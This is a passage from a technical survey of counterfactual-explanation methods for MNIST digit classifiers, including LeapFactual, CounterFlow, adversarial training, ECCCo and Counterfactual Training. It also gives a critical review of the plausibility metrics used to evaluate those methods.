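The network learns a velocity field. Given an image and a time t between 0 and 1, it outputs how fast each pixel's value should change at that moment. Integrating the field means starting with an image at t = 0, changing every pixel's value slightly according to its current velocity, recomputing the velocities, and repeating until t = 1. With 40 steps, a pixel that needs to fade from 0.9 to 0.1 at a constant speed has a velocity of −0.8 and loses 0.02 at each step.

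Training takes place one pair of images at a time:

1. Pick a starting image x₀, a final image x₁ and a random time t.
2. Blend them into (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁.
3. Show the network the blend and the time, and train it to output x₁ − x₀, the velocity that leads straight from one image to the other.

Different pairs often give conflicting velocities for similar images. If two nearly identical 9s are paired with different 4s, and only one of those 4s has ink at a spot that is blank in both 9s, the correct velocities there are 1 and 0. At the start of the path, the image does not show which 4 is the target, so the network learns to output the average, 0.5. Later in the path, the rest of the image may show which 4 is forming, and the velocity can adjust. The resulting paths are therefore not always straight, and the network learns more easily when similar images have similar partners.

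The same procedure works on codes instead of images. A network can also take a class label as input, so that one network learns a different flow for each digit.

### LeapFactual: lifting and landing

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching to separate a digit's identity from its handwriting style. An ordinary VAE mixes the two in its latent code, so searching that code for a 4 can also change the slant or thickness of the strokes.

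In LeapFactual, Cao and colleagues train a flow to turn random noise into the VAE codes of real digits. During training, the flow also receives the label that the classifier gave each digit, so the noise only has to account for what the label doesn't specify. To turn a 9 into a 4, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards with the label 9, then forwards with the label 4. Cao and colleagues call these steps lifting and landing.

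Suppose codes were single numbers, with 9s centred on 5 and 4s centred on −5, and the same spread in both classes. A 9 with the code 5.7 is 0.7 above the average for a 9, perhaps because it slants. Lifting subtracts that average and leaves 0.7. Landing adds the average for a 4 and gives −4.3, which is still 0.7 above the average for its class.

Cao and colleagues' proof that lifting removes exactly the class information assumes that, at the optimum, the lifted code depends only on the handwriting, which is most of what needs to be proved. Training also never pairs a 9 and a 4 by the same person, so a value of 0.7 is not guaranteed to mean the same slant in both classes.

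A full leap goes far beyond the boundary, which is at 0 in this example. LeapFactual therefore takes partial leaps and checks the label after each one. If every leap covered a tenth of the way, the code would go from 5.7 to 4.7, then 3.7, and so on, reaching −0.3 on the sixth leap. Once the label is 4, lifting and landing use the same label and cancel out, so the edit stops growing. If the classifier assigns a third digit along the way, the next lift uses that digit's label.

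Cao and colleagues compared this version with two others on Morpho-MNIST, a form of MNIST with tools for measuring the shape of each digit. One was a direct search over the VAE's code, as in REVISE. The other was a conditional VAE, which takes the label as an extra input and edits the digit by swapping that label. The table shows how often the classifier assigned the target label and how much three measurements of the digit changed on average.

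| Method | Validity | Change in stroke length | Change in thickness | Change in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 82.8% | 24.7% | 17.2% | 29.1% |
| Conditional VAE | 94.2% | 30.0% | 8.6% | 30.7% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 21.3% | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| LeapFactual with injection | 99.1% | 27.3% | 9.0% | 27.8% |

LeapFactual changed thickness less than half as much as the direct search did, and thickness has little to do with which digit an image shows. Changes in length and width are harder to interpret, because turning a 1 into an 8 requires changing both. The measurements compare each edited digit with the VAE's reconstruction of the original rather than with the original itself, so they leave out reconstruction error.

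The direct search may not be a strong baseline. Cao and colleagues attribute its failures to vanishing gradients, where the classifier's output barely responds to small changes in its input. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem with a loss computed on probabilities and avoided it by using logits, so a different loss might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

The last row adds a step called injection. After the label has changed, LeapFactual repeats the landing step with the target label but weakens or skips the lifting step, which pushes the code deeper into the target class. Cao and colleagues argue that an image just past the classifier's boundary may still lack the features of a real 4, because the classifier's boundary differs from the true one.

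Injection increased all six of the changes in shape they measured, including the three in the table, although they say it does not compromise similarity. It raised validity by less than half a percentage point. The case for injection on digits therefore depends on whether the results look more convincing.

Photographs of galaxies provide better evidence. Cao and colleagues edited images for a weak classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, and tested the results on a stronger one. The stronger classifier assigned the intended label to 47% of the images made without injection and up to 82% of those made with it. Adding the injected images to the weak classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding the ordinary edited images lowered it to 79.7%. Injection evidently moves an image towards the true class, which is useful for training. These results don't establish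 that the injected image is a better explanation of the weak classifier, whose prediction had already changed.

### CounterFlow: from one digit to another

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow that starts from the original digit instead of noise and ends at a digit of the target class. The flow works on pixels throughout, rather than on a code. The network receives both the original and target labels, so a single model covers all 90 ordered pairs of different digits.

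No dataset contains the correct 4 for each 9, so the training procedure has to match them. It draws 256 images that the classifier labels as 9s and 256 that it labels as 4s, encodes them all with a VAE, and pairs each 9 with the 4 whose code is closest. A thin, slanting 9 is therefore likely to be paired with a thin, slanting 4.

The loss has two parts:

flow-matching loss + λ × t × classification loss.

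The flow-matching loss is the one described above. For the classification loss, the procedure moves the blended image a further 5% of the way along the network's proposed path and checks whether the classifier gives it the target label. Multiplying by t makes the classification loss count for more towards the end of the path. On MNIST, λ is 0.1.

Sevellec and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Without the classification loss, 68.9% of the edits reached the target class. With the classification loss alone, 48.9% did, and the images no longer resembled photographs. With both parts, all of the edits reached the target class.

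On MNIST, CounterFlow reached the target class in 99.6% of cases. Sevellec and colleagues measure realism and closeness with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. FID was 105.70 between the edited images and real digits of the target class, the lowest of the three methods tested, and 3,224.54 between the edited images and the original class. Pairing training images at random instead of by their codes raised these figures to 111.98 and 3,634.20 but barely changed the share of edits that reached the target class, which was 99.4%.

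LeapFactual stayed closer to the original class in this test but had the worst score for realism. The third method, C3LT, uses a GAN and needs a separate set of models for each pair of digits. The computing costs differ widely:

| Method | Operations per edit | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 223.86 million | 480.81 million |
| CounterFlow | 174.66 million | 4.64 million |
| LeapFactual | 0.86 million | 56,950 |

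CounterFlow is much smaller than C3LT but needs only 22% fewer operations per edit. LeapFactual needs about 1/200 as many operations as CounterFlow. CounterFlow's efficiency, which Sevellec and colleagues emphasise, is therefore clear compared with large GANs and diffusion models, but not compared with LeapFactual, the other flow-matching method for digits.

The realism score also has a weakness specific to the MNIST test. FID needs a network to extract features from the images, and Sevellec and colleagues used the classifier they were explaining. CounterFlow's flow had been trained to satisfy that same classifier. A pattern that fooled the classifier could therefore improve both validity and the realism score, even if the digit looked no more realistic to a person.

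### Whether these edits are minimal

Sevellec and colleagues describe CounterFlow's edits as minimal, but their own illustrations suggest that smaller edits would have changed the label. The illustrations show the classifier's prediction at each stage of several edits, and in most of them it changes early. They say the rest of the path refines the digit within its new class. The final image is therefore well past the decision boundary. If the path were straight and the label changed a quarter of the way along, an edit a quarter of the size would have been enough.

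The training procedure helps explain this, because nothing in the loss rewards stopping near the boundary. The flow-matching loss trains the network to produce a real digit of the target class, which usually lies some distance past the boundary. The classification loss applies at every stage of the path, though weakly at first, so it rewards the network for changing the label early.

The closeness scores don't show whether the edits are minimal either, because FID compares whole sets of images. If a method turned every 9 into a 4 in someone else's handwriting, each edit would be much larger, but the score could stay the same as long as the overall mix of handwriting did. Measuring minimality would require the distance between each original and its own counterfactual, and ideally the distance at which the label first changed.

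Stopping CounterFlow when the classifier's answer changes would give a smaller edit but might give a worse image. The network trains on blends of two digits, and a blend a quarter of the way from a 9 to a 4 still has the top of the loop at three-quarters strength. A person would probably read it as a 9. Showing both the early image and the final one would be more informative than showing either alone, since the early image would show where the classifier's answer changed and the final one would show which digit the edit was moving toward.

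REVISE, Min-Edit and LeapFactual without injection stop when the label changes or soon after, while PIECE and LeapFactual with injection deliberately go further. Even the edits that stop at the boundary are small only compared with other images the generator can produce, so a smaller edit to the pixels may well exist.

### Whether the edit explains the classifier

A more serious objection is that a strong generator may show what 4s look like rather than what the classifier uses to recognise them. Suppose a classifier tells 9s from 4s only by the length of the horizontal stroke. A generator trained on real 4s will tend to lengthen the stroke and open the top of the loop together. Only the longer stroke changes the label, but a person looking at the edit will notice the open loop and wrongly conclude that the classifier uses this sensible cue.

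Checking validity does not answer this objection, because the classifier does label the edited image a 4. To answer it, one would have to restore the top of the loop, keep the longer stroke, and see whether the label changed back.

PIECE offers a partial answer. It estimates what is normal for a 4 from the images that the classifier labels as 4s, whether or not the labels are correct, because Kenny and Keane wanted to model what the classifier had learned. It also changes only features inside the classifier, and only in directions that the classifier's weights favour. In the example, a classifier that ignored the loop would have no feature for it, so the edit would not include opening the loop. But the GAN still has to generate an image with the changed features, and if it has learned that long strokes go with open loops, it may open the loop anyway.

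Using one network both to classify digits and to edit them is a more thorough solution. In *ECINN*, the invertible network that draws the edit is also the classifier, so no second network influences what the edited 4 looks like. *Clarity* (2022) trains a classifier directly on a VAE's codes and reports more realistic counterfactuals than REVISE produces for a classifier trained on images. Neither approach helps someone who needs to explain an existing classifier, because an explanation of the new classifier may not hold for the old one, even if both are equally accurate.

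LeapFactual and CounterFlow both group their training images by the classifier's labels. As with the prototypes in the previous section, two accurate classifiers would produce nearly the same groups even if they used different features. Only CounterFlow's classification loss could make the edits depend on which classifier is used. However, Sevellec and colleagues note that this kind of guidance can exploit small patterns that make a classifier fragile, so it may add something closer to the haze than to a stroke.

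One way to test the objection is to change the classifier but keep the method the same, as Sevellec and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. They removed a step that prepares the classifier's input, which lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. The edits were still 100% valid, and both FID scores stayed within two points of their earlier values. They take this as a sign that the method works for different classifiers, but the results would also be expected if the edits mostly reflected the photographs.

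With a classifier trained to resist small changes, validity fell to 83.5%, but the edits scored better for realism than with any other classifier. The classifier therefore does affect the outcome, at least when it is hard to fool. Determining whether the impaired classifier received the same edits as the original one would require comparing the two edits of each photograph, because averages over thousands of images cannot show this.

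## Training the classifier so that its smallest edits look like digits

The toy classifier's smallest edit looks like a haze because its weights do. Most of the methods described so far leave the classifier unchanged and steer the search away from such edits. The alternative is to change the classifier so that even a plain search, with no autoencoder or generator, finds an edit that a person can read.

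### Adversarial training

The standard way to do this is adversarial training, which trains a network on images edited to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the true digit, and S is the set of allowed edits, usually those that change no pixel by more than ε. The inner problem is to find the allowed edit that raises the network's loss the most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the network still labels the edited image y.

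Mądry and colleagues solve the inner problem by projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst edit. To see how much worse an edit they might be missing, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The edits it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, so a much worse edit is probably hard to find with gradients. Their best MNIST network was still more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

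A linear classifier shows why this training removes faint patterns. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, an attacker can cut the toy classifier's lead by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, far more than the lead of 1.4. Adversarial training subtracts this loss from every lead, so some weights reduce the lead more than they increase it. If 9s have 0.05 more ink at some pixel than the midpoint between 9s and 4s, a weight of w there adds 0.05w to the average lead of a 9 but lets the attacker remove 0.1w. At the top of the loop, where 9s might exceed the midpoint by 0.4, the same weight adds 0.4w, so it still increases the lead after the attacker removes 0.1w.

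Now suppose that training leaves weights of 0.1 on 28 pixels along the top of the loop and zero elsewhere, and that the 9 again leads by 1.4. The smallest edit then removes half the ink from each of those 28 pixels. Its L2 size rises from 1 to about 2.6, and a person can see what it does.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that ignoring weak evidence can reduce accuracy. Their artificial data has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones that each lean slightly towards the right class. With 1,600 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can reverse the average, and accuracy then falls below 1%. Adversarial training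 yields a classifier that uses the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Any classifier that is 99% accurate on this data without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under it.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weaker pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. In deeper networks, adversarial training made the gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the loss, look much more like the digit.

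However, this training protects only against the edits in S. If S limits the change to each pixel, the training does little to stop an edit that changes a few pixels completely, as the results for σ-zero showed. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) argues that no earlier network, including that of Mądry and colleagues, had adversarial edits that were both large and meaningful to people.

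### Analysis by synthesis

The paper's own classifier uses analysis by synthesis. It learns a separate model of the images of each digit and labels a new image with the digit whose model accounts for it best. An image is classified as a 4 only if the model of 4s could plausibly have produced it.

A simplified version of the classifier, which scores each digit by the distance from the image to the nearest example that digit's model can draw, shows why a haze fails. Suppose an image of a 9 is at a distance of 2 from the nearest drawable 9 and 5 from the nearest drawable 4. An edit of L2 size s changes each distance by at most s, so closing the gap of 3 takes an edit of at least 1.5. An edit of exactly 1.5 succeeds only if it moves the image directly away from the 9s and directly towards the 4s. A haze that neither model can draw adds about the same amount to both squared distances, so the image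 remains closer to the drawable 9s.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* tested its classifier with many attacks, including a new one designed to exploit the classifier's structure and another that minimised the number of changed pixels. It reports state-of-the-art robustness under the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. Most successful edits moved the image strongly towards the point where a person would see something between the old digit and the new one.

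That is good behaviour for a classifier, but it shows a limit of minimal edits in general. If a classifier drew the boundary between 9 and 4 exactly where people do, its smallest edit would produce a digit that people could not tell was a 9 or a 4.

### Searching an ensemble

Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, count such in-between digits as failures. They want counterfactuals to be realistic and unambiguous, and they try to achieve both by using the classifier's own uncertainty instead of a generative model. Ambiguity corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which arises where the classes overlap. Lack of realism corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, which arises where there is too little data to determine the answer.

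Their classifier is an ensemble of 50 small networks whose probabilities it averages. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, where entropy is zero for a certain answer and grows as the probability spreads out.
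- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the networks' individual entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

If two networks each give an image a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 9, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network is instead certain the image is a 4 and the other is certain it is a 9, the averaged probabilities and total uncertainty are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic.

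An ordinary search for a high probability reduces both parts of the uncertainty. Once the average probability of a 4 reaches 99%, the total is at most 0.11 bits, which occurs when the other nine digits share the remaining 1% equally. Since neither part can be negative, neither can exceed 0.11 bits. Schut and colleagues prove the limiting case, that zero loss implies zero entropy, and therefore use no separate penalty for uncertainty.

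The search adapts the greedy method of Papernot and colleagues:

1. Compute the gradient of the networks' average loss for the target digit.
2. Choose the pixel with the strongest effect and change it by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Stop when the average probability of the target reaches 99%, or after 3,920 steps. No pixel may change more than five times.

An unrealistic image can still have low uncertainty, because the networks can all be wrong in the same way. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same kind of data learn the same weak features, which would explain why an edit that causes one to misclassify an image often does the same to another. Sokol and colleagues note that a linear model's confidence increases with an image's distance from its boundary, even in regions with no training data. Fifty ordinary networks might therefore all classify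 a haze as a 4. Schut and colleagues reduce this risk by also training every network on adversarial examples, made in a single step that changes each pixel by at most 0.15.

They compared the method with two others on 100 test digits, repeating the comparison with ten random seeds. The table reports IM1, the ratio of autoencoder errors described earlier, which is lower when the image suits the new class better.

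| Method | IM1 | L1 size |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 1.12 | 47.7 |
| Schut and colleagues | 0.98 | 38.3 |

The advantage over the prototype method is less secure than it looks. Schut and colleagues tuned their own settings but took those of the prototype method from its authors' software, and each prototype came from a single training image. They also left out difficult targets, such as turning a 6 into a 2. The score itself is doubtful too, since it rates the greedy attack about as highly as the prototypes. (Schut and colleagues dropped its companion, IM2, after it failed a basic check.)

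A second experiment gives better evidence that retraining helps, because the search stayed the same while the classifier changed. Adding networks improved IM1 until there were about ten, and then IM1 levelled off. Adversarial training improved IM1 further but made the edits larger.

The pictures show sensible changes. For example, to turn a 0 into a 3, the search added a stroke in the middle and removed ink from the left and right sides. The strokes are more jagged than real handwriting because the search changes one pixel at a time and nothing in the loss rewards smoothness.

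### Measuring faithfulness

A convincing edit is better evidence of what the classifier has learned if no generator helped make it realistic. To measure what the classifier has learned directly, Altmeyer and colleagues treat it as if it could also generate images. They define an image's energy for the class 4 as minus its logit for 4, and take the image's probability among 4s to be proportional to exp(−energy). An image with a logit of 12 is then about 7.4 times as likely as one with a logit of 10.

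Samples from this distribution show what a typical 4 looks like according to the classifier. The sampler starts from a random image and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step so that the samples vary. A counterfactual is faithful to the extent that it resembles these samples.

Their search method, Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals (ECCCo), minimises

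class loss + λ₁ × distance from the original + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × size of the prediction set.

The last term uses conformal prediction, which predicts a set of labels instead of a single label. Held-out images determine how inclusive the sets must be to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. A clear 4 might get the set {4} and an ambiguous one {4, 9}, so penalising large sets discourages ambiguous edits. Later work by the same group omits this term because faithfulness turned out to depend mainly on the energy.

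Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo's edits are plausible if and only if the classifier has learned a realistic picture of the data. This isn't true of REVISE, whose autoencoder can make an edit plausible without making it faithful to the classifier.

The energy is an imperfect record of what a classifier has learned. Adding the same number to all ten logits changes the energy but not the probabilities, and that number could differ from image to image. Two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every possible image could therefore have different "faithful" 4s. Ordinary training does not determine which 4s are right, because its loss depends only on the probabilities.

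If the search is held fixed, the plausibility of ECCCo's edits can serve as a test of the classifier. In the bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Appachi Senthilkumar (2024) ran this test on four small MNIST networks, using ECCCo without the conformal term. One network was trained ordinarily and the others adversarially, with different limits. The table gives accuracy on unaltered digits and under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.2. Implausibility is the average dissimilarity between an edit and the 100 nearest real images of the target digit.

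| Training limit per pixel | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility after a longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |

Adversarial training helped large edits far more than small ones. The strongest training reduced implausibility by only about 6% when the search stopped as soon as the target digit's probability passed one half, but by 43% when the search continued until the gradient had almost vanished. Part of the reason may be that an edit just past the decision boundary still resembles the original, which keeps it far from real images of the new digit however good the classifier is.

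The weakest adversarial training produced most of the improvement without reducing the network's accuracy, although the network still had almost no resistance to the test attack. The result may not extend beyond images, since adversarial training on tabular Californian housing data made the edits from the longer search less plausible.

### Counterfactual Training

Adversarial training improves explanations as a side effect. *Counterfactual Training*, from January 2026, makes them part of the training objective. While the network is learning, the procedure repeatedly searches for counterfactuals, usually with ECCCo, and uses them to correct the network. It minimises the sum of four terms, each with its own weight apart from the first:

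- The classification loss is the ordinary one, computed on real images.
- The contrastive term is the energy of a real image of the target digit minus the energy of a counterfactual for that digit.
- The adversarial term is the classification loss on an image from early in the search, before any pixel has changed by more than a set limit. This image keeps the original's label.
- The last term penalises large squared energies, which would otherwise make training unstable.

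Suppose the search turns a 9 into an unconvincing 4 with a logit of 9 for the class 4, while a real 4 has a logit of 7. The contrastive term is then −7 − (−9) = 2. Training reduces this term by lowering the generated 4's logit and raising the real 4's. As the counterfactuals become more like real 4s, the two adjustments increasingly cancel out. The adversarial term adds little computation, because its images come from a search that the procedure has to run anyway.

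The paper's largest reduction in implausibility, up to 90%, was on artificial data arranged in concentric circles. On MNIST, the average distance between a counterfactual and real images of its target class fell by 6.4%. A second measure, which compares whole sets of images, was too noisy to show a difference. The counterfactual edits also became 41% larger in L1 norm. Every search reached its target digit before and after the change in training.

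A figure in the paper shows one 0 edited into the other digits, and the results are recognisable only after counterfactual training. The figure supports the numerical results but covers only one original image. The tests also used ECCCo, the same method that generated the counterfactuals during training, so they do not show that a plain search would do equally well.

On the real datasets, including MNIST, the retrained networks withstood gradient attacks much better than conventional ones. Their accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially for only one dataset, a set of credit records. The attacks were milder than those in the thesis, since the largest changed each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.05 on the scale used here.

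*Counterfactual Training* also tests versions with only the contrastive or only the adversarial term. Each term helped on its own, and on MNIST the full objective gave more plausible edits than the contrastive term alone. On artificial data, using REVISE instead of ECCCo during training usually gave the worst results. The paper attributes this to REVISE's autoencoder doing the learning that the classifier should do.

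### Explaining a different classifier

All of these methods, like the networks that both classify and draw digits, explain a new classifier rather than the one a person may already have. The toy classifier and its robust replacement both classify the original as a 9, but the toy classifier relies on a faint pattern across the whole image, while the replacement relies on the top of the loop. An edit that half-erases the loop explains the replacement well, but it would mislead someone who had received the toy classifier's answer.

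The owner of an existing network might be able to fine-tune it instead of training a new one. In tests on artificial data, *Counterfactual Training* still improved the edits when the first half of training was conventional. But fine-tuning changes the network, so the new edits would not explain decisions made before the change.

Retraining also takes more computation. An inner search of 40 steps needs about 40 extra gradient calculations for each batch of images, and Appachi Senthilkumar avoided convolutional networks for this reason. Mądry and colleagues found that a network must be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary digits. Schut and colleagues trained 50 networks instead of one. Counterfactual training of a convolutional MNIST network took 30 to 45 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for conventional training.

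Supporters of retraining can reply that an implausible edit such as the haze reveals a real defect in the classifier, and that it is better to repair the defect than to hide it by having a generator produce a neat 4. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend using faithful counterfactuals to tell trustworthy models from unreliable ones. This is a strong argument for an owner who can replace the classifier.

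Faint patterns may not all be defects. The weak features that Tsipras and colleagues describe carry real information about the label, and a classifier that ignores them makes more mistakes on ordinary data. In the thesis, the strongest adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered digits from 1.9% to 3.1%. Training that is too strong can also make a classifier ignore changes that turn one digit into another. Whether the extra errors are worth accepting depends on how likely someone is to tamper with the images and how much the classifier's users need to understand its answers.

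## Scoring plausibility, and how far the scores agree

Nobody knows the true distribution of handwritten 4s, so plausibility scores use computable substitutes, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the distance to a sample of real 4s, or the output of a second classifier. Most of the rankings in the previous sections depend on one of these scores, and an edit that does well on one can do badly on another.

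### Autoencoders trained on a single digit

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two scores, IM1 and IM2, along with their prototype method. Write N for an autoencoder trained only on the new class, O for one trained only on the original class and A for one trained on all ten digits. The first score is

IM1 = ‖x′ − N(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − O(x′)‖² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A value below 1 favours the new digit. The edited 5 that passed as a 3 but still looked like a 5 had an IM1 of 1.81, and the more convincing 6 had 1.04.

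An image that has barely changed can also score close to 1. This table uses invented errors for edits that should turn a 9 into a 4. The rows with noise assume that both autoencoders remove the noise and otherwise rebuild the 9 as before, so the noise adds its squared size to both errors.

| Edited image | Error of the 4s' autoencoder | Error of the 9s' autoencoder | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
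| The original 9, unchanged | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| The same 9 with a haze of squared size 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same 9 with noise of squared size 9 | 11 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Another 9, unchanged, that both rebuild well | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Adding the same amount to both errors moves their ratio towards 1, so noise improves the score of a 9 that nobody would read as a 4. The last row has no added noise, but an autoencoder trained on 4s may still rebuild some 9s well because the two digits share most of their strokes. A score of 1.1 is also good by published standards, since the best version of the prototype method averaged 1.10.

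IM1 also depends on how easy each digit is to rebuild. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) show a 1 edited into a 7 and into a 0. The two results look about equally realistic, but the 7's score is twice as good, perhaps because an image with more ink produces larger errors. They recommend IM1 only for averages over many images, and cite a proposal by Mahajan and others to report the two errors separately. That would expose the noisy 9 in the table, because both of its errors are large.

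The second score is

IM2 = ‖N(x′) − A(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε).

A low IM2 means the two autoencoders produce similar reconstructions, which is supposed to indicate a typical member of the new class. But the formula never compares the reconstructions with the edited image, so a messy image scores zero if both autoencoders turn it into the same clean 4. Hvilshøj and colleagues found an almost completely black image with a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, presumably because a blank image is easy for both autoencoders to rebuild.

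Van Looveren and Klaise divide by the L1 norm to make the score comparable between digits. This works if a blank pixel is 0, but they scaled their pixels from −0.5 to 0.5, so blank and fully inked pixels both add 0.5 to the norm. Every purely black-and-white image of 784 pixels then has a norm of 392, and the division no longer corrects for the amount of ink. An image with 100 inked pixels would have a norm of 100 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the same pair of reconstructions gets a score almost four times lower on their scale.

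Schut and colleagues tested the scores on real training images of the target digit, which served as ideal counterfactuals, and on random images from EMNIST, a related collection of handwritten characters, which served as bad ones. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups at the 5% level, but IM2 did not. This is a good reason to drop IM2, but it is weaker support for IM1, because a character from another dataset is easier to detect than a 9 with a faint haze. A significant difference between group averages also doesn't mean that IM1 can distinguish good individual images from bad ones.

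### Distance to real examples

Implausibility scores avoid autoencoders by comparing the edit with real images of the target digit:

implausibility = average of d(x′, x) over a sample of real images x.

A low value is good if d is a distance. If d is squared L2 and the sample contains every 4, the best-scoring image is the pixel-by-pixel average of all the 4s, which is a blur. Using only the nearest 4s, as Appachi Senthilkumar did, reduces this problem. But an algorithm that returned a copy of a training image would then score very well, however little that image resembled the original.

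Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?*, use the structural similarity index (SSIM) in place of a distance. SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. For matching windows a and b, it is

(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)),

where the μs are the windows' average pixel values, the σ²s are their variances, σₐ_b is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1. High values are therefore good, although Kareem and colleagues still call the result implausibility.

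Two blank windows also score 1, and most of an MNIST image is blank, so an untouched 9 can score as fairly similar to a 4. But SSIM is very sensitive to faint marks on a blank background. If half of the pixels in a blank window gain 0.071, as in the version of the toy classifier's haze that respects the pixel limits, the window's similarity to a blank one falls from 1 to about 0.03 with the usual constants of 0.0001 and 0.0009. SSIM therefore penalises the haze, but a low average may reflect faint background marks more than a badly shaped digit.

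### Comparing whole sets of images

The formula for the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Sevellec and colleagues used for CounterFlow, is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂) − 2 tr(√(Σ₁Σ₂)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average network features of the two sets of images, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real 4s have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and edited 4s have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Zero is the best possible score.

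The FID score depends on which real images the edited images are compared with. Hvilshøj and colleagues used the test set the edits came from, so a method that returned every original unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. Comparing images edited into 4s only with real 4s prevents this, although FID would still not account for which edit belongs to which original, as in the CounterFlow test.

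Van Looveren and Klaise noticed the same problem with a different statistical test for sets of images. When they pooled all ten digits, the search without a prototype or autoencoder scored well because most of its edits still resembled their originals. So they tested each digit separately, with equal numbers of images for every version of their method, which left only eight images per version for the 1s.

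### Asking another classifier

Hvilshøj and colleagues propose two scores that use additional classifiers. They reason that noise-like edits usually exploit one particular network, so a separately trained network should be less likely to accept them. Their oracle score is

oracle score = share of edited images for which f(x′) = o(x′),

where o is the oracle classifier. A high value is good, although an edit that fools both networks also counts as a success. The formula measures agreement, which creates another loophole. If a method returns the original 9 and both classifiers label it a 9, they agree. The score makes sense only for edits that have already changed the first classifier's answer, and Hvilshøj and colleagues restrict it to those.

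The Label Variation Score (LVS) is for data with several labels per image. For each kind of label l, researchers train an oracle o_l and compute

LVS = average of JS(o_l(x), o_l(x′)),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if the oracle's prediction stays the same. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if the oracle moves from certainty about one label to certainty about another, and about 0.31 if it moves from certainty to an even split between the two. A good edit has a high LVS for the label it is meant to change and a low LVS for unrelated ones.

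LVS measures how far the prediction moves but not which digit it moves toward, so an edit meant to turn a 9 into a 4 scores just as well if it produces a 7. It also misses changes to anything without a label, and standard MNIST has only one label per image.

### Neighbouring pixels

Kareem and colleagues propose Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image of n pixels, it is

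I = (n / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average pixel value, wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j touch (diagonally or side by side) and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all these weights. Take a row of four pixels with values 1, 1, 0, 0. Its Moran's I is 0.33, while a row with values 1, 0, 1, 0 scores −1. Strokes therefore raise the score, and specks and checkerboards lower it.

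In one example, an original 7 scored 0.72. Three edits made with a generative adversarial network scored between 0.69 and 0.73. The prototype method's edit scored 0.45, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in the bottom right corner.

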